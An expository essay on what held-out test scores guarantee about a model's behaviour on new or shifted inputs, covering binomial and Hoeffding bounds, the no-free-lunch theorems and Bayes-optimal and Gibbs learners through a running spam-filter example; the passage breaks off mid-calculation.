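# Does performance on a held-out evaluation bound a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those tested?

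## What does a held-out evaluation measure?

A held-out evaluation tests a machine-learning model on examples that its developers kept out of its training. To build a spam filter, for instance, developers collect emails that people have already labelled and run a program that searches for a rule fitting the labels. A rule can fit those emails simply by memorising them, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of how well it will classify new ones. Developers therefore usually split the data, training on one part and testing on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. Many benchmark scores for language models rely on the same practice, as do claims that a system failed none of several thousand safety tests. Probability theory supports a narrower reading of such results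 than the one people often give them, which is that they guarantee how the model will behave on any future input.

### The setting

In a spam filter for one company's email, an input is a message. The target, written $f$, is the true relation between inputs and correct outputs, here the labels "spam" and "not spam". The learner is the procedure that turns training data into a model. The model, written $h$ and called the hypothesis in older papers, is the fixed input-output rule that training produces. The training set contains $m$ examples. The held-out set, also called the test set or evaluation set, contains $n$ examples, and developers use it only to measure the finished model. If the number of possible inputs is finite, it is written $N$.

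A loss function assigns each output a number that measures how bad it is, given the correct one. The simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the average loss is the error rate.

The test distribution $P$ gives each possible message the probability that it comes up in a single draw. The support of $P$ is the set of messages with positive probability. Nobody knows $P$ for real email, and the company has only a sample from it. The quantity of interest is the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) error $e$, the probability that $h$ errs on a fresh input from $P$. The company can observe the measured error $\hat e = k/n$, where $k$ is the number of mistakes on the held-out set. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines the distribution over pairs of input and label, so the results below also hold when two employees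 would label the same message differently.

In Bayesian statistics, a prior assigns every possible target a probability before any data are seen, and a posterior gives the probabilities after the data. A prior for spam might give more probability to targets in which a few words determine the label. The ordinary guarantee for held-out tests requires neither a prior nor a posterior and holds for every target and every learner, which is a large part of its appeal.

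### The guarantee and its conditions

The guarantee holds only if the model is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out set and the held-out examples are independent draws from $P$. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his treatment, and the strength of every result depends on it.

Under these conditions each test is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability $e$. The number of errors then follows the binomial distribution:

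$$\Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ errors}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} e^j (1-e)^{n-j}.$$

The measured error therefore equals the true error on average, with standard deviation $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$, where $e$ is the true error and $n$ is the number of test inputs (Hsu, 2023, *Some uses of the binomial distribution*). A filter with a true error of 2%, tested on 10,000 messages, will typically have a measured error within a few tenths of a percentage point of 2%.

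An upper bound on $e$ depends on a chosen small failure probability $\delta$, say 0.05. The bound is the largest value of $e$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would still have had probability at least $\delta$. If the true error were larger than this, the probability of seeing so few errors would have been less than $\delta$. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the held-out set, the true error is no larger than the bound. This is the exact binomial bound, and it is almost as tight as possible. Langford notes that for any model with a large enough true error, it fails in just a fraction $\delta$ of cases.

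A looser bound is easier to compute by hand. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 an inequality for sums of independent bounded variables, which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives in its general form. For losses between 0 and 1 it becomes

$$\Pr\left(|\hat e - e| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp(-2nt^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured and true errors differ by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Hoeffding's inequality also covers graded losses, such as a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of an answer, where the coin model does not apply. But it ignores how little the error count varies when errors are rare. Langford compares the two bounds using a weather rule that was wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality places the true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and the exact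 calculation between 0.30 and 0.47.

Neither bound depends on the model's size, the number of possible inputs or how the model was trained. The same test gives the same guarantee for a large neural network as for a list of forbidden words, provided that each was fixed before the test.

Choosing among models by their held-out scores breaks that condition, because the best score partly reflects luck on those particular examples. Google explained in a post on machine-learning competitions that when a team adjusts its model after seeing a score, the model becomes dependent on the held-out data, so the score can keep improving while true performance does not. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates restores the bound if the candidates were listed in advance, but they aren't when a developer keeps adjusting a model in response to its scores.

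Test questions that leak into the training data do similar damage. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access. Preventing this leakage is one of the programme's purposes, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

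Suppose the filter makes no mistakes on 10,000 held-out messages. A model with true error $e$ gets through $n$ independent tests without a mistake with probability $(1-e)^n$. Requiring this to be at least $\delta$ gives

$$e \le 1 - \delta^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the right-hand side is $2.996/10{,}000$, or about 0.0003. The company can have 95% confidence that the filter errs on no more than about 3 in 10,000 messages from $P$. Statisticians call the shortcut $3/n$ the rule of three. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.012, about forty times weaker. Some authors instead report the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allots 2.5% to each side and gives 0.00037.

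The most common error bars give the wrong answer when a model makes no mistakes on the test. They extend about two estimated standard errors either side of the measured error, and with no mistakes the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Langford objected to this in 2005, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the same method in evaluations of language models. In its simulations with 100 questions, the method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, does not help when there are no mistakes either, as *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out, because every resample of zeros is all zeros.

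Bowyer and colleagues prefer approximate or Bayesian intervals to the exact one, which tends to be wider than necessary. The choice hardly matters for a test with 10,000 successes and no errors. If one starts by treating all error rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the posterior after such a test also puts 95% of its probability below 0.0003. The Bayesian figure is a probability about this filter, given that starting assumption, whereas the confidence bound is a property of the procedure. If many companies each tested a filter this way, at most 5% would compute a bound below their filter's true error rate.

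With an error bound of 0.0003, a mail service that handles a million messages a day could still make 300 mistakes a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a mistake.

The figure also depends on the 10,000 tests being independent. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of reading-comprehension benchmarks, where several questions concern the same passage, and a hard passage is likely to make a model miss more than one. The same problem can arise with spam. If the 10,000 messages came from 100 mass mailings, with 100 near-copies of each, and the filter always treated the copies alike, the test would amount to 100 trials, and the bound would be about 0.03.

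### An average over P

All these bounds apply to the average error over $P$, not to the error on any particular input. Suppose the filter blocks every invoice from one supplier, and these invoices make up one message in 5,000. Its error rate on those invoices is 100%, but if it makes no other mistakes, its true error over $P$ is 0.0002, which is within the bound. Its chance of passing 10,000 tests without a mistake is $(1-0.0002)^{10{,}000}$, about 13.5%.

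One can instead ask about a single input. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt, sample many answers, use a classifier to label each as harmful or harmless, and apply the exact binomial interval to the count. The only randomness is in the model's choice of words, and the bound covers only that prompt and the settings under which they sampled. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In one of their examples, the same prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

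It is often unclear what $P$ is for a public benchmark, because its creators usually wrote or selected the questions rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) proposes explicit statistical models for benchmark results. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Only generalized accuracy involves a distribution $P$ beyond the benchmark itself, and a claim about it needs some reason to treat the benchmark's questions as draws from that population.

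### Three kinds of new input

"New input" can mean several things, and how the guarantee applies depends heavily on which one is meant. Suppose the company tested its filter on 10,000 messages drawn at random from its incoming mail in March, which was all in English. Let $P$ be the distribution of that mail.

- (a) An input can be unseen but still come from $P$. A March message that was in neither the training set nor the held-out set is an example. The bound of 0.0003 includes such messages in its average, though it does not bound the error on unseen messages taken alone, which the literature calls off-training-set error.
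- (b) An input can come from a new distribution $Q$ that weights the same inputs differently. In April the company expands its dealings with the supplier above, and the invoices rise from one message in 5,000 to one in ten. Every one of these messages could have arrived in March. But the filter's error rate goes from 0.0002 to 0.1, and the only thing that has changed is the mix, so how far a test result carries over depends on how different $Q$ is from $P$.
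- (c) An input can lie outside the support of $P$. The company opens an office in Bangkok and starts to receive mail in Thai, which had probability zero in March. Two filters that agree on all English messages and disagree on every Thai one would get identical scores on any held-out set from March, so the score alone cannot favour either of them.

From here on, "dissimilar" inputs are those of kind (b) or (c). In both examples, the distribution of messages changes but the correct label for each message stays the same, which is called covariate shift. If the company decided in April to count newsletters as spam, their correct label would change, and the filter could become wrong about messages it used to label correctly.

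The boundary between (b) and (c) is sharp in mathematics but much less clear in practice. If one message in a billion in March was in Thai, Thai messages would belong to the support of $P$, and the Bangkok office would be a case of reweighting. But 10,000 draws would almost certainly have included no Thai messages, so the measured error would be the same whether the filter handled Thai perfectly or not at all.

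## Can a test set say anything about unseen inputs without assumptions?

The bound of 0.0003 on the spam filter's error is an average over all the mail in $P$, and some of that mail may repeat messages from the training set. Suppose a filter has memorised mass mailings that make up 60% of incoming messages, and guesses at random on the rest. Its i.i.d. error is 20%, and a held-out set from the same mail will give a similar figure, but the filter is wrong half the time on messages it has never seen.

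### Counting errors outside the training data

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute treats these as two different abilities. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he objects that the usual error measure lumps together recalling the training examples and generalising to new ones. To separate them he uses the off-training-set error. If $D$ is the set of inputs in the training data and $L$ is the loss, it is

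$$e_{\text{off}} = \frac{\sum_{x \notin D} P(x)\, L(h(x), f(x))}{\sum_{x \notin D} P(x)}.$$

The numerator adds up the loss on inputs outside $D$, weighted by how often they occur. The denominator is the probability that a fresh input lies outside $D$. If each mistake has a loss of 1, $e_{\text{off}}$ is the probability that the model errs on an input from $P$, given that the input was not in the training data. For the memorising filter, this probability is 0.5.

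Wolpert prefers this measure mainly because a lookup table can recall the training data perfectly without generalising at all. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) adds an analogy with science. If the inputs are possible experiments and the model is a theory, then $e_{\text{off}}$ measures how well the theory predicts the results of experiments that nobody has run yet.

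In earlier papers Wolpert called it the more natural measure of generalisation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) reply in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that this isn't clear when labels are noisy. If two employees might label the same message differently, a learner still has something to estimate about messages it has already seen. By 2021 Wolpert held the milder view that the measure is neither right nor wrong and is useful for telling the two abilities apart.

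### The no-free-lunch theorem

In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, a bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. The target labels each kind tasty (T) or not tasty (N), so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible targets. Suppose the training data contain six of the eight kinds with their labels. Only four targets agree with those labels, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds.

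A learner has to guess the two missing labels. The table gives its off-training-set error for each possible guess under each of the four remaining targets, assuming both untried kinds are equally likely.

| True labels | Guess T, T | Guess T, N | Guess N, T | Guess N, N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, T | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| T, N | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| N, T | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| N, N | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

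Every column contains one 0, two halves and one 1. The learner's predictions only determine which column applies, so every learner faces the same spread of errors, with an average of 1/2. Even if all six training bowls were tasteless, a learner that predicts more tasteless bowls has the same average error as one that predicts a sudden change.

Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. It assumes that there are finitely many inputs and outputs, that the training labels depend only on the target's values at the training inputs, and that the learner knows about the target only through the training data. Averaged over all targets with equal weight, the distribution of error on inputs outside the training set is then the same for every learner. If the prior over targets is uniform, this also holds given any particular training set. The theorem covers the error rate and other losses for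 which no guess is safer than another when all labels are equally likely. It can fail for squared error on a numerical scale, where a guess in the middle is safer than one at either end.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, prove a simple no-free-lunch result. Under a uniform prior, the labels of different inputs are independent. An unseen input is therefore equally likely to have any of the $|Y|$ possible labels, whatever the training data, and any guess is wrong with probability $1 - 1/|Y|$, which is 1/2 for two labels and 9/10 for ten. They remark that someone who applied this prior to the colour of the sky would still think green just as likely as blue tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

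Schaffer (1994) states in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that positive performance in some learning situations must come with an equal amount of negative performance in others.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied the theorem to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learners. Cross-validation trains each learner on part of the data, measures its error on the rest, and picks the learner with the lowest error, whereas anti-cross-validation picks the one with the highest. Both are fixed procedures for turning training data into a model, so both count as learners, and they rank equally under the theorem. Wolpert conceded in 2020 that actual targets on which anti-cross-validation does better are difficult to construct. The theorem still implies that, summed over all targets, its wins over cross-validation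 are as large as its losses.

A related result, that every learner does badly on some target that another learner gets exactly right, does not depend on an average over targets. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, takes $2m$ equally likely inputs and gives the learner $m$ training examples. At least half of the inputs remain unseen, and if the labels are random, the learner is wrong on half of those on average. Its i.i.d. error, averaged over the possible targets, is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected error must be at least that high on some target. A learner that always outputs that target would make no errors on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this result as the valid lesson of the no-free-lunch results because it requires no assumption about which targets are likely.

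### Wolpert's argument about test sets

These theorems compare learners, whereas a held-out evaluation measures one finished model. A good score might show that this model is better than others. In a 2001 review, Wolpert considered what the theorems imply for test sets and found that the answer depends on which inputs one counts.

Suppose four of the six labelled kinds of oatmeal are for training and two are for testing. Whether the model gets both test bowls right or both wrong, the two remaining kinds can still have any of four labellings, and the table still applies to them. So if we count errors only on inputs in neither the training data nor the test data, the test result doesn't change the average over targets. In general, we can treat the test examples as extra training data, and the no-free-lunch theorem then covers all the remaining inputs.

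We can also count errors on all four kinds of oatmeal outside the training data, including the two that were tested. A model that got both test bowls right then has an average error of 1/4, and one that got both wrong has an average error of 3/4. So far, the test result matters only because this average includes the tested bowls.

If the examiner draws test inputs independently at random from the part of $P$ outside the training data, the exact binomial bound and Hoeffding's inequality hold for $e_{\text{off}}$ as they do for the i.i.d. error, whatever the target is.

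When $N$ is large, it seems odd that a test could give a tight confidence bound on the error over all inputs but no information about the error over the untested ones. With a million possible inputs and 1,000 tests, the tested inputs are about a thousandth of the total, so including or excluding them can hardly change the error.

### A perfect score on a coin-flip target

Suppose there are $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ equally likely inputs and a model is trained on 1,000 of them. The examiner tests it on another 1,000 distinct inputs, drawn at random from the remaining 999,000, and it makes no mistakes. Suppose also that a fair coin decided the correct label of each input, which is the same as a uniform prior over all targets.

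The labels of the other 998,000 inputs have no connection with anything observed, so the model's expected error on them is still exactly 1/2. Its expected off-training-set error, which includes the 1,000 correct answers, is 0.4995. Yet the exact binomial calculation for 1,000 tests without a mistake gives a 95% confidence bound of 0.003. (Drawing distinct inputs instead of independent ones makes the bound slightly more cautious than it needs to be.)

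The bound's guarantee still holds, because it allows the bound to fall below the true error in up to 5% of test draws. When the target is a coin flip, a model usually makes between 470 and 530 mistakes in 1,000 tests, which puts the bound a little above 1/2. A perfect score has probability $2^{-1000}$, or about one in $10^{301}$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a gap of 1/2 between measured and true error to $e^{-500}$, or about one in $10^{217}$, which is far above the probability of a perfect score.

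Two different probabilities are involved. In a confidence statement, the target is fixed and the test inputs are random. If the target is such that $e_{\text{off}} > \varepsilon$, then

$$\Pr(\text{no errors in } n \text{ tests} \mid f) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

In the no-free-lunch statement, the data are fixed and the target is random. Under the uniform prior,

$$E[\text{error on untested inputs} \mid \text{training data, test result}] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

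In the example, excluding the tested inputs changes the error by at most about 0.001, so whether one counts them does little to explain the puzzle. Adding 0.001 to the confidence bound gives a valid confidence bound on the untested inputs too, for every target. That bound still isn't the probability that this particular model is good given that it passed this particular test.

Bayes' theorem connects the two statements. Whatever the prior, the probability that a model has $e_{\text{off}} > \varepsilon$ and also passes the test is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, because the inequality holds for each target separately. Dividing by the overall probability of passing gives

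$$\Pr(e_{\text{off}} > \varepsilon \mid \text{no errors}) \le \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\Pr(\text{no errors})}.$$

The denominator is the probability one would have assigned to a perfect score after training but before the test. Under the coin-flip prior it is $2^{-1000}$, so the right-hand side is enormous and the inequality is useless. But if one had given the model even a one-in-a-million chance of a perfect score, then after 1,000 tests without a mistake, the probability that its error exceeds 3% is at most about 6 in 100 million.

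This happens quickly even if the prior probability that the model is right everywhere is one in a million and the coin hypothesis gets the rest. Under the coin hypothesis each answer is correct with probability 1/2, so every correct answer doubles the odds that the model is right everywhere. After 20 correct answers in a row, the two hypotheses are about equally likely. After 40, the odds are about a million to one in favour of the model being right everywhere. After 1,000, they are about $10^{295}$ to one, and the expected error on untested inputs is practically zero.

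The uniform prior prevents this only because it assigns a probability far below one in a million to the hypothesis that the model is right everywhere. After conditioning on the training data, that probability is $2^{-999{,}000}$, a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point. This prior is hard to describe as an absence of opinion, because someone who holds it is almost certain, before any test, that the model will be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs.

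A sceptic could instead assign a one-in-a-million probability to the model being right on 1,000 particular inputs and wrong on all the others. The test would rule out that hypothesis unless the sceptic had named in advance the exact 1,000 inputs that the examiner later drew at random. No such luck is needed if the sceptic can foresee what kind of input the test will contain. "Right on English messages, wrong on Thai ones" fits the results of any number of March tests as well as "right everywhere" does, so a conclusion about Thai mail has to come from a prior belief that connects it with English mail.

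Researchers often argue that when the training set is tiny compared with $N$, i.i.d. error and off-training-set error are almost equal, so a guarantee about one that holds for every target carries over to the other whatever the prior. Wolpert rejects this argument in his 2020 chapter, however large $N$ is. He thinks such guarantees condition on the wrong thing, because they fix the target, which is unknown, and average over the data, which are known. He is right that one cannot turn the confidence statement into a probability about this model without a prior, and in the coin example the two disagree completely. For inputs from the tested distribution, though, a very weak assumption is enough to make them agree.

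### The dispute over the uniform average

Much criticism of the no-free-lunch theorems concerns the equal weight they give to every target. Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's conservation law but argue that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the uniform prior as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Under that prior, the best guess about the next unseen input remains fifty-fifty however many examples a learner has seen, so all learners perform equally. Baxter (2019), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, a note written in 1999, objects instead that Wolpert's theorem applies only when training and test inputs cannot overlap.

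One response is to propose a better prior. Lattimore and Hutter use one that favours simple targets. A target's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that produces its labels from the inputs. Under this prior, some learners beat guessing. Lattimore and Hutter describe the general advantage they can prove as extremely weak, and they believe that even the best learner is unlikely to do well without good training data.

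Lattimore and Hutter's example of bad training data is close to the problem of dissimilar inputs. The inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is the first digit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is likely to be "always 0", which is wrong on all eight of the other strings. (With so few strings the details depend on the programming language, but Lattimore and Hutter say this stops mattering in larger versions.) An evaluation that held out some of the first eight strings would still give "always 0" a perfect score. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead to a confident mistake when the data come from only part of the range of inputs. If a coin toss decides whether the learner sees each of the sixteen strings, the data come from the whole range, and the same preference will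 very likely lead the learner to the right rule.

Wolpert argues that knowing the real world is not uniform is not enough to justify a learner. A non-uniform prior might favour learner A over learner B, but it might just as well favour B over A. If one averages over all possible priors with equal weight, each target gets the same average probability by symmetry. The calculation then reduces to the uniform average over targets, and the learners tie again. To justify a learner, one has to say what structure the world has and show that the learner suits it. Even in the most favourable case, where the learner's prior is the distribution from which the target really comes, off-training-set error can rise as the training set grows, according to Grossman, Knill and Wolpert (1995), in *Off-Training-Set Error for the Gibbs and the Bayes Optimal Generalizers*.

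Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that weighting priors equally needs as much justification as weighting targets equally did. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a distribution from which real-world targets are drawn. They think Wolpert wrongly shifts the burden of proof by asking users of a learner to show that the true prior suits it, when he hasn't justified his own equal weighting of priors.

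Wolpert later wrote that the no-free-lunch theorems do not presuppose a uniform universe or recommend the uniform prior as an expression of ignorance. On this account, the uniform average is just a mathematical device for proving that no learner is better than another without some assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald have grounds for reading his 1996 paper differently, since he argued there that uniform distributions over targets represent the average case. Wolpert's later account is easier to defend, but it implies less, because a mathematical device gives no reason to expect an error of 1/2 from a filter that has just passed 10,000 tests.

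### Guarantees relative to a class of models

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also argue that many standard learners take two inputs, the data and a class of models that the user supplies, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The user's choice of class expresses assumptions about the problem. One can then ask whether the learner does as well as that class allows. This model-relative justification doesn't require any belief about which targets are likely in general.

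For a class of $K$ models, consider the learner that picks the one with the fewest mistakes on $m$ independent training examples. Its expected i.i.d. error satisfies

$$E[e] \le e_{\text{best}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2m}},$$

where $e_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest i.i.d. error of any model in the class. With a million models and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 0.026. This holds for every target. The opposite learner, which picks the model with the most mistakes, comes within the same distance of the worst model in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore think it absurd to say that the two are equally justified.

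They explain in their appendix how this can be consistent with Wolpert's theorem, even when i.i.d. and off-training-set error are almost the same. Under the uniform prior, both learners have an expected off-training-set error of 1/2. The bounds then imply that the best and worst models in the class also have errors close to 1/2. When the target is a series of coin flips, any class the user fixed in advance consists almost entirely of models that are no better than guessing, so it makes little difference which one the learner picks. The learners' errors differ meaningfully only when the class contains a model that predicts better than guessing.

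The same inequality applies when a developer chooses among $K$ finished models by their held-out scores, with $n$ test examples in place of $m$. For 100 models and 10,000 examples, the expected error of the highest scorer is within about 0.015 of the best model's, and that of the lowest scorer is within about 0.015 of the worst model's. This is a good reason to prefer cross-validation to choosing the lowest scorer, provided the candidates differ.

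Wolpert speculates that comparing learners target by target might eventually provide a rationale for cross-validation. The theorem equates only their average performance. Learner A could have the same average as learner B, yet beat it by a wide margin on a few targets and lose narrowly on many others, without ever losing by a wide margin. For now, he attributes cross-validation's popularity to an implicit prior that is very hard to write down. He observes that researchers argue about whether to favour smooth targets or models with few parameters, but nobody disputes the prior behind contests that rank learners on hidden test data.

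A test of a single finished model is the case $K = 1$. The class then contains only that model, and the user doesn't have to assume that it is any good, because the test measures that. The user still has to make an assumption about how the examples arise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that their guarantees rely on independent draws from one distribution, and that one can relax this to processes whose statistics stay constant over time, but not much further. The company's April mail, with its new mix of invoices and its messages in Thai, doesn't meet even this weaker condition.

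## How do Bayes-optimal and Gibbs learners do on inputs outside their training data?

The no-free-lunch theorems give every target equal weight. Grossman and colleagues instead studied Bayes-optimal and Gibbs learners whose prior is correct, meaning that the target comes from the distribution the learner assumes. More training data often lowers such a learner's expected error on inputs it has not seen. But when some inputs are much more common than others, more data can raise this expected off-training-set error, even though it cannot raise the expected i.i.d. error.

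### Two ways to use a posterior

Both learners use Bayes' theorem to turn the prior $\Pr(f)$ into a posterior, given training data $d$:

$$\Pr(f \mid d) \propto \Pr(d \mid f)\,\Pr(f).$$

If the labels contain no noise, this means ruling out every target that disagrees with the data and scaling up the probabilities of the others until they sum to 1.

The Bayes-optimal learner then gives, at each input $x$, the output with the least expected loss:

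$$h^*(x) = \arg\min_y \sum_f L(y, f(x))\,\Pr(f \mid d).$$

With two labels and a loss of 1 for each mistake, the Bayes-optimal learner takes a weighted majority vote. Each remaining target counts toward the label it assigns to the input, with a weight equal to its posterior probability.

The Gibbs learner doesn't hold a vote. It draws one model at random from the posterior and uses that model for every input:

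$$\Pr(\text{the learner picks } h \mid d) = \Pr(f = h \mid d).$$

Suppose that, given the training data, a new message is spam with posterior probability 0.9. The Bayes-optimal learner labels it spam and is wrong with probability 0.1. The Gibbs learner's random model labels it spam with probability 0.9, and the target independently does the same. The two disagree with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. In general, if the less likely label has posterior probability $p$, the expected errors are

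$$p \quad \text{(Bayes-optimal)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2p(1-p) \quad \text{(Gibbs)}.$$

The Gibbs learner's expected error is therefore at most twice the best possible, as Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) observe in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*. The ratio is close to 2 when the label is nearly certain and falls to 1 when both labels are equally likely. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports a similar factor for log loss, which penalises a learner for giving low probability to the correct label. In a model with $r$ parameters, the loss above the unavoidable minimum is roughly $r/2m$ for the Bayes-optimal learner and $r/m$ for the Gibbs learner for large $m$.

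One reason to study the Gibbs learner, despite its higher average error, is that the Bayes-optimal learner's answers may not match any possible target when taken together. Suppose that exactly two of three messages are spam and that each of the three possible pairs is equally likely. Each message is then spam with probability 2/3, so the Bayes-optimal learner labels all three as spam and gets exactly one wrong, an error of 1/3, whichever pair is the true one. The Gibbs learner picks one of the three pairs at random, so its answers always match a possible target. It labels every message correctly a third of the time and gets two wrong otherwise, for an average error of 4/9.

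Both learners differ from one that picks the single most probable target. Suppose one target has posterior probability 0.1 and labels a message "not spam", while ten others have probability 0.09 each and label it "spam". A learner that picks the most probable target is wrong about this message with probability 0.9. Haussler and colleagues warn that this method may have a high error rate even though it has the best chance of identifying the target exactly.

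### Why more data does not hurt on a fixed question

Suppose a new message has a posterior probability of 0.5 of being spam, and the next training example will change that probability to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If the prior is correct, the possible new values must average 0.5, because any other average would already be a reason to change the estimate. The Bayes-optimal learner's expected error on this message falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the Gibbs learner's falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

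This works for any spread of new values because both errors are concave functions of the probability of spam. Their average over several probabilities is therefore never greater than their value at the average probability. A new example may leave the learner less sure about the message, but it cannot increase the error on average.

Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, attribute the Bayesian version of this result to the total evidence theorem, which is, informally, that a decision-maker gets the highest expected utility by using all the available observations. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, write that the Bayesian version is true in general for suitably defined Bayes-optimal learners with a correct prior, when averaged over that prior.

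Grossman and colleagues reach the result through a relation between probability distributions that they call refinement. Let $x$ be the test input, $y$ its correct output and $d$ the training data, and let $\Pr_m$ be their joint distribution when the training set has $m$ examples. Then $\Pr_{m+1}$ is a refinement of $\Pr_m$ if some rule $T$ turns each test input and larger training set $(x', d')$ into a pair $(x, d)$ in such a way that

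$$\Pr\nolimits_m(x, d, y) = \sum_{(x', d')\,:\,T(x', d') = (x, d)} \Pr\nolimits_{m+1}(x', d', y).$$

The rule in their proofs keeps the test input and deletes the last training example. When the equation holds, someone who deletes one of $m+1$ examples faces exactly the same problem as someone who only ever had $m$.

With $m+1$ examples, a learner could ignore the last one and match the lowest expected error possible with $m$. The Bayes-optimal learner has the lowest expected error of any learner with the same data, so it does at least as well with $m+1$ examples as with $m$, which completes the proof. The argument holds for any loss function and any amount of label noise.

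The Gibbs learner doesn't minimise its expected loss, so it needs a different proof, and this one puts a condition on the loss. If $v$ is a list of numbers, one for each output, that add up to zero, the loss must satisfy

$$\sum_{y, y'} L(y, y')\, v_y v_{y'} \le 0.$$

For zero-one loss the left-hand side is $-\sum_y v_y^2$, and for squared error it is $-2\left(\sum_y y\, v_y\right)^2$. Neither can be positive, so both losses satisfy the condition. The condition rules out losses that are lower when the prediction disagrees with the target. Under such a loss, more data would increase the Gibbs learner's loss by making its model agree with the target more often. The Bayes-optimal learner avoids this problem because it would predict the less likely label.

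When test inputs are drawn fresh from $P$, deleting the last training example does leave the same problem with one fewer example. The expected i.i.d. error of either learner therefore never rises with more data, provided that the loss meets the stated condition in the Gibbs case.

The same reasoning holds for a test input that doesn't come from $P$, as long as the choice of input doesn't depend on the training data or the target. So if the prior is correct, the expected error on a Thai message cannot rise as the company adds English mail to its training set, though it might not fall either, since the prior may not connect the two languages.

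### How fast the error falls

An error that never rises could still fall very slowly. Haussler and colleagues bound the speed for two labels without noise. Their bound uses the VC dimension of the set of possible targets, which is the largest number of inputs that those targets can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is $V$, the expected i.i.d. error after $m$ examples is at most

$$\frac{V}{m+1} \quad \text{(Bayes-optimal)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2V}{m+1} \quad \text{(Gibbs)},$$

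for any distribution of inputs and any correct prior. For example, suppose a spam filter scores ten numerical features of a message and labels it spam if a weighted sum passes some threshold. Rules of this form have a VC dimension of 11. After 11,000 examples the bounds are about 0.001 and 0.002.

They also prove a result that doesn't require random inputs. The inputs can be any sequence fixed in advance, and the learner predicts each label, then sees the correct answer before moving on. If there are $K$ possible targets, the expected number of mistakes is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 K$ for either learner. With a million possible targets, the bound is about ten mistakes, even if the sequence contains a million messages and switches from English to Thai halfway through.

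The ten mistakes can all come after the switch, though. Suppose there are twenty Thai messages, and the possible targets agree about all English mail but include every way of labelling those twenty, which makes $2^{20}$ targets, or just over a million. If they are all equally likely, the learner makes no mistakes in English and an average of ten in Thai, which is exactly the bound. The bound is still useful to a company that corrects its filter after every message, because it limits the total number of mistakes to expect from the switch. It doesn't help much if the company tests the filter once and then leaves it alone.

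### When error outside the training data rises

Off-training-set error differs from all these cases because the choice of test input depends on the training data.

Suppose only two messages are possible. The common one makes up 99% of mail and the learner already knows its label. The rare one makes up the other 1%, and a fair coin decided its label. With no training data, the expected error is $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$.

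Now give the learner one training example. With probability 0.99 it is the common message. Only the rare one is then left to test, and the learner has to guess. With probability 0.01 the example is the rare message, and the learner will make no mistake on the common one. The expected off-training-set error is

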